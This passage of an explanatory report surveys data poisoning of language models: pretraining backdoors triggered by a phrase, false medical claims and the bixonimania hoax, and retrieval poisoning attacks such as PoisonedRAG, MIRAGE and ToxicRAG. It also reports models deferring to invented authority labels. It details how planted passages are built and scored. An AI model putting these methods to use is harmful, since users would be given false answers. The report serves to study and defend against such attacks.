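| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |
| (extrapolated) | 1 trillion | 0.00004% | 595,000 |

The share fell more than twentyfold between the smallest model and the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

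The same pattern appeared in two other settings. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but how often the trigger changed the language depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that the model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

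This is strong evidence for these backdoors at these sizes, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could get 250 such documents into a real corpus. The team put them directly into the training data, and a filter that scores web pages for quality would probably discard many pages of random tokens. Wikipedia would also be difficult to use. Even if each edit had a 6.5% chance of getting into a dump, 250 successes would take about 3,850 attempts, and an editor would easily recognise several hundred words of nonsense.

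### From gibberish to false beliefs

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a response to a trigger phrase. Their result doesn't show that 250 web pages can make any model repeat any false claim. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so adding clean text provides hardly any examples of something else following it. But a claim that a common vaccine is dangerous has to compete with every accurate page about that vaccine, and a bigger corpus will usually contain more of those pages.

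It's therefore plausible that the number of documents needed to teach a model a false claim grows with the number of true documents on the same subject. If a corpus has 500 documents about a rare drug, adding 250 false ones makes a third of the total false. If it has a million documents about depression, the same 250 make up only 0.025%. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that the names of specific medicines were among the rarest, while terms related to depression and stroke were among the most common. By this reasoning, specific medicines would be easier targets than depression or stroke.

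Neither experiment tests this. Alber and colleagues planted false claims with no trigger, but set their doses as percentages of the training data. Their attack is closer to what a propagandist or a seller of fake cures would want. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text but planted no claims. An experiment could settle the question by holding the number of false documents fixed and varying the number of true ones on the same subject.

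Souly and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who needed only 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. These can include the name of a person or product, so the attack comes close to planting an opinion. But an attacker can't add fine-tuning examples by publishing a web page unless a developer happens to collect that page for fine-tuning.

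### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers keep training a model on other text after any given document, which might undo that document's effect. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoors slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned text, but the researchers couldn't explain the pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three cases to compare and declined to draw a rule from them.

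They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial assistant goes through, so they don't describe their attack as complete. They consider earlier findings on this question inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of fine-tuning, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they added theirs after pretraining.

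For false medical claims, the evidence comes from Alber and colleagues, who tried three common remedies:

- They told the model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers.
- They gave it the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts along with each prompt.
- They fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers, going through the whole set ten times.

None of the three remedies significantly reduced the harmful output. For the first two, this is weak evidence that they don't work. The team tested them on the model with 0.001% poison, which produced only slightly more harmful output than before, so a small sample might not show a significant improvement even if a remedy removed the whole effect. As the team points out, the models also had no training in following instructions or using supplied documents. A commercial assistant might benefit more. The fine-tuning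 test is more informative because it used a model with a hundred times as much poison, but the questions ranged across medicine and may have barely covered the poisoned subjects.

### An invented eye condition

A Swedish experiment showed false medical claims passing from public websites into chatbots' answers. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania, in which too much screen light supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server in early 2024.

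The team had filled the papers with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the text stated that the paper was invented, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

A system that read only the abstract would have missed most of the jokes. The second preprint, *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), has a pun on "BS" in its title, but its abstract describes an ordinary-looking randomised trial of 50 people, half of whom spent twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks. The abstract's one obvious error is that it gives the wavelength as 500–700 nanometres, which runs from green to red rather than blue.

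In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT all gave answers that treated bixonimania as a real condition. Some questions named it, and others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Some answers are better evidence than others that the models drew on the fake material. Copilot could have made up its reply that bixonimania was "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" from the name alone. Gemini's answer attributed the condition to blue light, a detail that must have come from the fake material unless the question supplied it.

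When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and they brought up bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses. A patient with sore eyes would probably have received sensible suggestions before hearing of bixonimania, so the risk was greater for someone who had already read about the condition and asked for it by name.

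Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how training data shapes a model. She describes Common Crawl as the start of that process and says chatbots now also take in live information from the internet. The dates suggest the early answers came from live search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and the chatbots were repeating the claim by the end of April. Developers usually need months to collect a corpus, train a model and release it, whereas a search engine can index a new page within days.

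The dates also make it doubtful that the chatbots gave their early answers because the preprints looked academic. The first preprint went up on 26 April and the second on 6 May, so for most of April the blog posts were the only source. By 2025 the chatbots could have learned the claim in training, retrieved it, or both. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would have been a simple test, but Osmanovic Thunström doesn't describe doing this.

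If the chatbots retrieved the claim, a threshold of 250 documents is irrelevant. A search for a made-up word finds only pages that use it, and the hoaxers had written all of those pages.

Other researchers then cited one of the fake papers in a peer-reviewed article in the medical journal *Cureus*, which described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this led the chatbots to take the condition more seriously, though she reports no comparison of their answers before and after. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. The journal's papers also appear in PubMed Central, one of the collections that Alber and colleagues had classed as stable.

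The preprint server withdrew the second fake paper on 10 April 2026, within days of news coverage that exposed the hoax. The paper had been online for 23 months, and any corpus collected in that time may still contain it without the withdrawal notice.

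## False passages added to a Wikipedia-based retrieval system

The chatbots that repeated the bixonimania hoax probably found it by searching. Retrieval lets a false passage change answers as soon as it enters the collection a system searches, without retraining. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five false passages per targeted question in collections built from Wikipedia and the web, and the systems usually gave the false answer more than 90% of the time. With a single planted passage, which is closer to what somebody could get into Wikipedia, the rate falls to about half.

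### The retrieval and generation conditions

The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it. Zou and colleagues worked out two conditions that a planted passage must meet:

- **Retrieval condition:** the passage must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to select it.
- **Generation condition:** the passage must lead the model to the attacker's answer once the model reads it. The team checked this by giving a model the planted text with no other passages.

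Getting a passage retrieved and getting the model to believe it can be conflicting goals. A copy of the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer, while a fluent false paragraph may convince the model but differ too much from the question to be retrieved. The team therefore built each passage from the question itself and about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presented the wrong answer as fact.

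On the Natural Questions question set, planted passages containing only the question always reached the model but produced the wrong answer in 3% of trials. When the passages contained only the false statement, the retriever selected 48% of them, and the attack worked in 69% of trials. When they contained both, the retriever selected 96%, and the attack worked in 97% of trials. On a second set, HotpotQA, the false statement alone worked every time. This matters because a Wikipedia paragraph that opens with a search question would look out of place.

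### Similarity search with five passages

Researchers call the list of numbers that a retriever computes for each text an embedding. To score a passage against the question, Zou and colleagues mostly used the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results:

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The retriever passes the highest-scoring passages to the model, five in this case.

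Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about Alder Bridge, a fictional bridge, and the second measures how much it is about opening dates. The question "When did Alder Bridge open?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The bridge opened in 1932, and the attacker wants the model to output 1947.

| Passage | Embedding | Score | Opening year given |
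|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.94 | 1947 |
| History of the bridge | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.92 | 1932 |
| Introduction to the bridge's article | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.90 | 1932 |
| Design of the bridge | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.78 | none |
| List of other bridges | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.74 | none |
| The river below | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.54 | none |

The planted passage scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. The retriever returns the top five passages, which do not include the one about the river. The model now has to choose between 1947, which appears in one passage, and 1932, which appears in two.

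If the attacker plants five passages with that score, they fill all five places and no passage giving 1932 reaches the model. In tests on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were false. The attack worked in 48% of trials with one false passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from crowding out the true passages that would contradict the false ones.

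### What PoisonedRAG found

The Natural Questions and HotpotQA collections came from Wikipedia and held 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages. The third, MS-MARCO, held 8.8 million passages from web pages. The team attacked 100 questions from each set, all with short factual answers, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the system's reply. Before the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly using Google's PaLM 2.

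The table shows the success rates for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever and plants five passages per question.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
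| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

When the team repeated the attack on a larger collection of 21 million passages from the December 2018 dump of English Wikipedia, it still worked in 94% to 100% of trials. The planted passages only have to outscore others on the same subject, so adding millions of unrelated ones makes little difference. An operator probably wouldn't notice the attack by trying other questions, because planted passages turned up for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers.

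The attack succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering. *Architecture Matters* (2026) overlooks this experiment when it states that nobody had previously tested such attacks on agents, though most later studies do use the simpler design that retrieves once and then answers.

Zou and colleagues tried four defences:

- **Rewording the question before the search** lowered success on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.
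- **Removing exact duplicates** changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded every passage differently.
- **Flagging text with high perplexity** failed because the planted passages were fluent. A threshold that caught most of them also caught many genuine passages.
- **Retrieving 50 passages instead of five** helped most. It cut success on HotpotQA from 99% to 41%, since the five false passages now had to compete with 45 others. But it makes every answer more expensive, and an attacker can respond by planting more passages.

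### Attacking without knowing the exact question

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not require knowing the exact words of a question, which an attacker can rarely predict. The attacker plants one document without seeing the collection, the retriever or the model. To write it, the attacker takes a genuine document and changes its facts. A language model then generates questions that six kinds of reader, from novice to expert, might ask about it, and works them into the prose. Finally, the attacker revises the document repeatedly, using a substitute retriever and model to score each draft.

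The team tested this on biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe), with 1,000 trials for each and GPT-4o mini writing the answers. These documents are much longer than the passages in PoisonedRAG. The collections were also far smaller than PoisonedRAG's, at roughly 2,000 to 40,000 documents, so there were fewer other documents that could be retrieved instead of the planted one.

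Chen and colleagues calculate their success rates only over the trials in which the retriever found the planted document. On BioASQ, the retriever found it in 75.7% of trials and the attack worked in 78.3% of those, or 59% of all trials. The table gives success rates over all trials, calculated by multiplying the two percentages, and includes an adapted version of PoisonedRAG for comparison.

| Attack | BioASQ | FinQA | TiEBe |
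|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, attacker knows which fact people will ask about | 59% | 96% | 75% |
| PoisonedRAG, same conditions | 39% | 83% | 54% |
| MIRAGE, question may concern any fact in the document | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| PoisonedRAG, same conditions | 9% | 17% | 12% |

MIRAGE works well even when the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the question, but the attacker still needs to know what the question will be about. When the question could concern anything in the document, the attack failed in more than 80% of trials.

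Retrieving more passages did not help against MIRAGE. When the team raised the number of passages from five to 20, the retriever found the document in 95% of trials instead of 76%. The success rate among trials where it found the document fell from 78% to 63%, so overall success stayed at about 60%. In the HotpotQA test, all five planted passages were already reaching the model, so retrieving more could only add other text.

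The team also measured how easy the planted documents were to detect. Their perplexity was about the same as that of genuine documents. GPT-4o mini, asked to pick out tampered documents, caught only 2.6% of them. It caught even fewer of the PoisonedRAG documents (1.1%), so the low rate reflects the detector's weakness more than MIRAGE's disguise. The team instructed the detector to look for signs such as embedded commands, garbled text and content that seemed deliberately misleading, but gave it no other source to check the facts against. A Wikipedia editor who knows the subject or opens the cited source might do much better, but the team didn't test human reviewers.

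In two further demonstrations, GPT-5 accepted false claims from a website the team had set up. The team itself had added the site's pages to the search results, so the demonstrations don't show that GPT-5 would have found them otherwise.

### Newer models

*PoisonedRAG* tested models from 2023 or earlier. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested one-passage attacks on newer models, using the same three question sets. It also tested a different kind of passage, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which presents the false answer as an update, acknowledging that older sources gave the correct answer but saying that newer evidence has replaced it. Each cell gives the success rates on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

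| Model | PoisonedRAG, one passage | False update, one passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 / 44 / 25% | 44 / 57 / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 66 / 40% | 82 / 91 / 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30% | 76 / 91 / 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 / 46 / 35% | 60 / 49 / 46% |

With one false passage among the five, PaLM 2 gave the wrong answer in 48%, 54% and 44% of trials. GPT-5.5 did slightly better and GPT-5.2 did worse on two of the three sets, so the problem persists in newer models. False updates may work well because builders add retrieval partly to correct a model's outdated knowledge. A model that rejected every update would be safe from this attack but lose much of the benefit of retrieval.

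*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found large differences between models. Its attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios on GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 on Llama 4. None of these tests includes OpenAI's latest models.

The rates in the table are probably too high, because they count any reply that mentions the false answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question in a system using Llama 3 8B. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 replies contained the false answer, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it. Nine replies were unclear. If GPT-5.5 endorses the false answers it mentions at the same rate, its HotpotQA rate would fall from 46% to about 27%. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.5 and Llama 3 8B may handle conflicting passages differently.

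Zou and colleagues checked their automatic counts of successful attacks by hand on Natural Questions. The two counts differed by at most five percentage points for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever, and at most eight for one who knows its inner workings. With five planted passages, the model sees few true passages that would lead it to reject the false answer. In one mismatch, GPT-4 had written a false passage set "in an alternate universe". The reply repeated that framing and then gave the correct answer for the real world, but the automatic count still included it as a successful attack.

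In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded with one passage in 22% to 46% of trials, where a model judged whether each reply adopted the false answer. They tested only small models, on collections of 115 to 9,139 genuine passages. Their own attack, which adds invented endorsements by institutions, succeeded more often.

### Write access and Wikipedia's editors

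The main objection to these experiments is that they all start with the false text already in the collection. Lu and colleagues state that their study does not cover whether a real system would give an attacker such access. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish web pages or be an insider at a company. For Wikipedia, they cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles, and conclude that editing a few would be enough.

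But PoisonedRAG's headline results need five passages. Suppose the attacker puts each passage in a different article, and each has an independent 6.5% chance of getting into a dump:

P(all five get in) = 0.065⁵ ≈ 1 in 860,000

P(at least one gets in) = 1 − 0.935⁵ ≈ 28.5%

If any false passages get in, usually only one will. The overall success rate on Natural Questions is about 15%, instead of 97%, when the rates for one to five false passages are weighted by how likely each number is to get in. This assumes that the retriever finds every passage that gets in.

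The 6.5% figure is a minimum. Of the reverted edits, 32% had lasted more than an hour. If each edit had a 32% chance, the overall rate would be about 57%. But an editor who finds one false passage may well check the account's other edits, which would lower the rate.

These experiments only add text, but a Wikipedia editor can also change the true passages. In the Alder Bridge example, changing 1932 to 1947 in the history and the introduction would falsify both passages that give the right year. The retriever already selects those passages, so they would meet the retrieval condition without further work. The edit could therefore work as well as several planted passages until someone corrects it, unless another article gives the correct date. A changed year is also less conspicuous than a new paragraph.

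How long a false answer lasts depends on how the system uses Wikipedia. If the system searches the live site, the false answer disappears when an editor reverts the change, often within minutes. If it searches a stored copy, the false answer remains until the operator replaces the copy.

An attacker could also try to get past editors by dividing the claim. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) spreads a false claim over several passages, none of which states it outright, and leaves the model to infer it. The attack worked in more than 80% of trials, and models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable. An editor who sees only one of the passages might find nothing to revert. But all the passages have to survive editing, and the retriever has to select them together.

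Combining similarity search with keyword search may make this kind of poisoning harder. In *Semantic Chameleon*, hybrid search cut one attack's success rate from 38% to zero. That attack needed its documents to appear together. Hybrid search did little against MIRAGE, which uses a single document that the retriever still found in 73.8% of trials.

The objection about write access is weaker for collections that nobody reviews, such as a company's internal wiki or pages gathered by a crawler. An attacker may be able to add five passages to these collections as easily as one, so PoisonedRAG's original results are a better guide to the risk.

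## Whether official labels and named institutions sway a model

A model that reads a false passage often also reads true ones that contradict it, so an attacker might prefer the false passage to come from a ministry rather than a forum. Looking official could help the passage in three ways. First, a search engine may rank an official domain higher, which makes the model more likely to see the text. Second, the model may see the source's name or address and give the text more weight. Third, the passage may name authorities, which an attacker can do on any page they can edit.

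The effect of ranking is the hardest to isolate. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) lists the sites that four chat assistants cited most. Wikipedia was near the top for most of them. Facebook was too, though not for Perplexity. An assistant may cite a site often just because the site covers more subjects. A proper test would publish the same text on two domains and record how often assistants retrieve each copy. None of the studies discussed here did this.

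Benchmarks may also encourage developers to favour official domains. *SourceBench* (2026) grades the web sources that AI answers cite. It gives government and university sites, major news outlets and established brands five out of five for domain authority, so a poisoned government page would get full marks on that item.

### The same claim under different labels

Early work suggested that credibility had little effect on models' answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web paragraphs that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each of five models one paragraph from each side and recorded which side its answer took. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone didn't make a paragraph more convincing, and sometimes made it less so. Making a paragraph more relevant to the question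 helped considerably, even when the only change was an opening line saying the text was about that question. But the models weren't shown the web addresses, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would favour a ministry over a blog.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested source labels directly on 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, building or event that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The models couldn't know the answer because the team had made everything up. The team first showed the tables without sources, and then attributed each to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. They measured how far the labels moved the answer:

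source effect = probability of option A with labels − probability of option A without labels

Suppose a model gives one of two dates of birth a 50% probability without source labels. If the probability rises to 58% when that date is labeled as coming from a civil registry and the other as coming from a social media user, the labels' effect is 8 percentage points.

Across 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders, 11 of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second. The size of the effect depended heavily on the competing source. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, a government label gave a table a 29.6-point advantage over one marked as having no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over one attributed to a social media user. Most of the label's effect on that model came from having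 any source at all.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for this kind of test. *AuthorityBench* (2026), for example, asks models to score a domain's authority from 0 to 9 or to pick the more authoritative of two. When Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, the stated preference was the opposite of the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. In another 139, the stated preference favoured the same source as the behaviour but was much stronger.

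The names of real news outlets also sway models. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events. When the team swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this effect.

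How much a name swayed models also depended on the subject. Models chose papers labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in 19% when they were about computer vision. A false claim about a vaccine would therefore probably sway a model more under a health ministry's name than under a transport ministry's.

The team also warned that an impostor might benefit from using a similar name, because models recognise a source partly by how its name looks. The team didn't test impersonation, but it found that GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its full name and 53% of the time when given its X handle, @apfactcheck.

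These effects persist in newer models and in live search. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or research papers. They identified the sites each model favoured, then compared pairs of results in which the better result met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one. When a model selected only one of the two, it chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, but 2% of the time if the sites were reversed. Both figures are medians across models and types of search.

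The 68% probably overstates the effect of the label, since items from a favoured site may be better in ways the list of requirements didn't cover. But hiding the site names weakened the preference, and every model selected the same item more often when it had a favoured site's name on it than when it had a disfavoured one. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

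However, choosing a hotel is different from accepting a false statement, and Song and colleagues didn't test government sites. Schuster and colleagues tested government labels, but only on open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 with at most 72 billion parameters. None of these experiments measures whether a leading commercial model would favor a false page on a government domain over several accurate news reports.

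### Repetition against authority

A government label does little to stop a model from accepting a conflicting claim that appears twice. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table in this section shows how much each presentation changed the source effect, averaged across the 13 models.

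| How the social media claim appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

In both cases with two tables, every model ended up favouring social media over the government. With one table and two names, the models kept favouring the government. The second name therefore had little effect, and most of the change came from repeating the text. An attacker facing these models would need only a second copy of the claim among the retrieved passages, not many fake accounts.

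Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Removing duplicates would stop this exact attack, as the team acknowledges, but an attacker can reword each copy. The experiment didn't test reworded copies, but the PoisonedRAG results suggest they work too, since its five false passages per question were all worded differently.

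The test was artificial in other ways. The models chose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning step by step, and nothing they had learned in training could help them choose. Repetition might be less likely to mislead a model about a fact it learned in training, such as the capital of France.

### Text that calls itself verified

An attacker who can't get onto an official site can still write that a claim comes from an official or verified source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. With the note, seven of eight models switched to that wrong answer on 45–88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

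The researchers also compared the note with a prompt in which a user claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The table gives results for five of the models. The last two columns show how much each prompt raised or lowered the share of wrong answers on a separate set of questions.

| Model | Correct answers changed by the "verified source" | Effect of "verified source" | Effect of user claiming expertise |
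|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 points | +0.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 points | +20.8 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | +78.1 points | +15.2 points |

Developers have worked to stop models from simply agreeing with users, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 suggest that this doesn't stop models from deferring to sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can avoid both.

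Gemma 4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the note was hedged, 21% when it was assertive and 66% when it mentioned a verified source. The assertive note is the better baseline because a hedged note also signals doubt. The rise from 21% to 66% is good evidence that a claim of authority alone can change a model's answer, at least when no other passage contradicts it.

Kumar and Chopra found that the same endorsement swayed four open-weight models less when it was formatted as a retrieved document than when it was inserted as a note in the prompt. The models gave the wrong answer 41–70% of the time with the document, compared with 83–98% with the note. The document format is closer to a poisoned web page, but the test didn't include a live search or other documents.

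Weaker labels may make hardly any difference. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models were shown a mistaken draft on questions they could answer correctly by themselves. GPT-4o mini switched to the wrong answer in 17 of 64 trials when the draft was labelled as coming from a "teammate", 16 when it was labelled as coming from an "unverified tool" and 18 when it had no label. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched in 10, 8 and 10 respectively. The draft itself did have an effect, since GPT-4o mini switched only once without it. Neither label indicated any official standing, so the word "verified" could still have a strong effect.

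Official-looking formatting may also add little. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a false colour code for a made-up item. The model repeated the code in 57 of 60 trials when it arrived as the result of a database-style lookup, and in all 60 when it arrived as ordinary text. Both rates were so close to 100% that the test had little room to show a difference. The model also had no other information about the item, so it was fairly reasonable to rely on the only record available.

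### Invented institutions

A named authority may persuade a model more than an anonymous "verified source". In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models wrong hints on medical questions and attributed the hints to people with different levels of expertise. The models deferred more to hints from people with more authority. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar hierarchy and warns that attackers could exploit titles such as "Chief Medical Officer".

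ToxicRAG, the attack that Lu and colleagues tested on small models and small collections, plants a single passage that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes a made-up event that supposedly overturned it, and falsely attributes the new answer to as many as 15 institutions. In the researchers' example, the correct answer is that Greg Wise played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted passage says that older cast lists name Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a mistake and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

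The team attacked 100 questions from each of the three sets used to test PoisonedRAG, planting one passage per question. The table shows the share of replies that gave the false answer, as a range across four models.

| Attack | Cites authorities | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False update, fixed template | No | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| False update, reworded by a model | No | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
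| AuthChain | Yes | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | Yes | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

AuthChain, an earlier attack from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), combines a fabricated chain of evidence with an appeal to authority.

Retrieval was the main obstacle to ToxicRAG on MS-MARCO, where its success rate was 61–63%. Planted passages reached the model for only 66% of questions, so the attack nearly always worked when they did.

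The named institutions may not explain ToxicRAG's lead. It succeeded on 0 to 21 more questions out of 100 than the reworded false update, depending on the model and question set. But ToxicRAG also adds the made-up event and revises passages that fail a trial run, and the team didn't ensure that every attack faced the same questions. Wording alone can produce a gap that large, since rewording the false update, without adding any institutions to the recipe, raised its success by 12 to 31 points over the fixed template.

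The team's closest test of the endorsements varied the number of institutions from 5 to 25, which made little difference. The team never tested a passage with no institutions, so five may already be as persuasive as 25, or the institutions may have no effect. A better experiment would remove the endorsements, or attribute them to anonymous forum users, and keep the rest of the passage the same.

The story that an earlier answer has been superseded may account for most of the effect. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) describes another one-passage attack, whose designers independently came up with the same kind of story.

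### How far a model should defer

Trusting official sources is sensible when nobody is attacking. Suppose a health chatbot gets 1,000 questions and finds one official page and several forum posts for each. The official page is wrong for 10 questions, and most of the posts are wrong for 100. A chatbot that always follows the official page gives 10 wrong answers, while one that follows the majority gives 100.

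But an attacker chooses which question to target. If they can change the official page, the first chatbot will give the wrong answer no matter how many posts contradict the page. The second chatbot would still answer correctly, but a few fake posts could change its answer. Which chatbot is safer on that question depends on whether it's easier to alter the page or to outnumber the honest posts.

Training a model to be less swayed by repetition can make it more swayed by official sources. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the model's preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. A false government page would therefore have slightly more influence on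 the trained model.

Making a model ignore authority may also make it reject true corrections. Kumar and Chopra found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied an endorsement by a source, and removed it while the models were answering. In Qwen3.5, this cut agreement with the wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. But they didn't check whether the model would still accept a correct source when its own answer was wrong. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on their test, which also limits what builders can conclude from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.6%. A fair test would also count the true corrections that the model accepts.

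In one of Bronder's experiments, a warning label appears to have made Claude Opus 5 more cautious about true records without protecting it from false ones. The model repeated the false code in 14 of 24 trials without the label, and in 15 when extra fields marked the record as unchecked. When the record was correct, the model's right answers fell from 11 of 12 without the label to 3 of 12 with it. These samples are small.

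Anyone can type "verified by the health ministry" into a forum post, but publishing on the ministry's own domain requires some access to it. Builders should therefore have the system identify a source by the page's actual address and treat endorsements in the text as claims that need checking. This would stop attacks that use invented institutions and most that use lookalike names, but not a false file on a genuine government site.

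Checking the claim itself worked much better in Bronder's study. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 5 had a tool for looking up the correct code. It used the tool every time and repeated none of the 96 false codes. The instructions also differed in that run, so the tool may not fully explain the result. The tool also always returned the right answer, whereas one that looked the claim up on the poisoned page would have confirmed it.

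## Fake support numbers on government and university websites

Scammers have put false customer-service documents on genuine government and university websites, and AI search tools have given out some of the same phone numbers. The documents pose as guides to contacting an airline, a bank or a travel company. People who call reach a call centre that takes their card details or charges far more than the real company would.

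The fraud is older than chatbots. *Dial F for Fraud*, by Graphika, a company that tracks online manipulation, traces one false number back to at least November 2016. In *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, Ovide (2024) found apparent impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in ordinary Google results. That same week, a group of search specialists said it took them about 22 minutes to get Google to highlight a false business number.

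### PDFs on university drives

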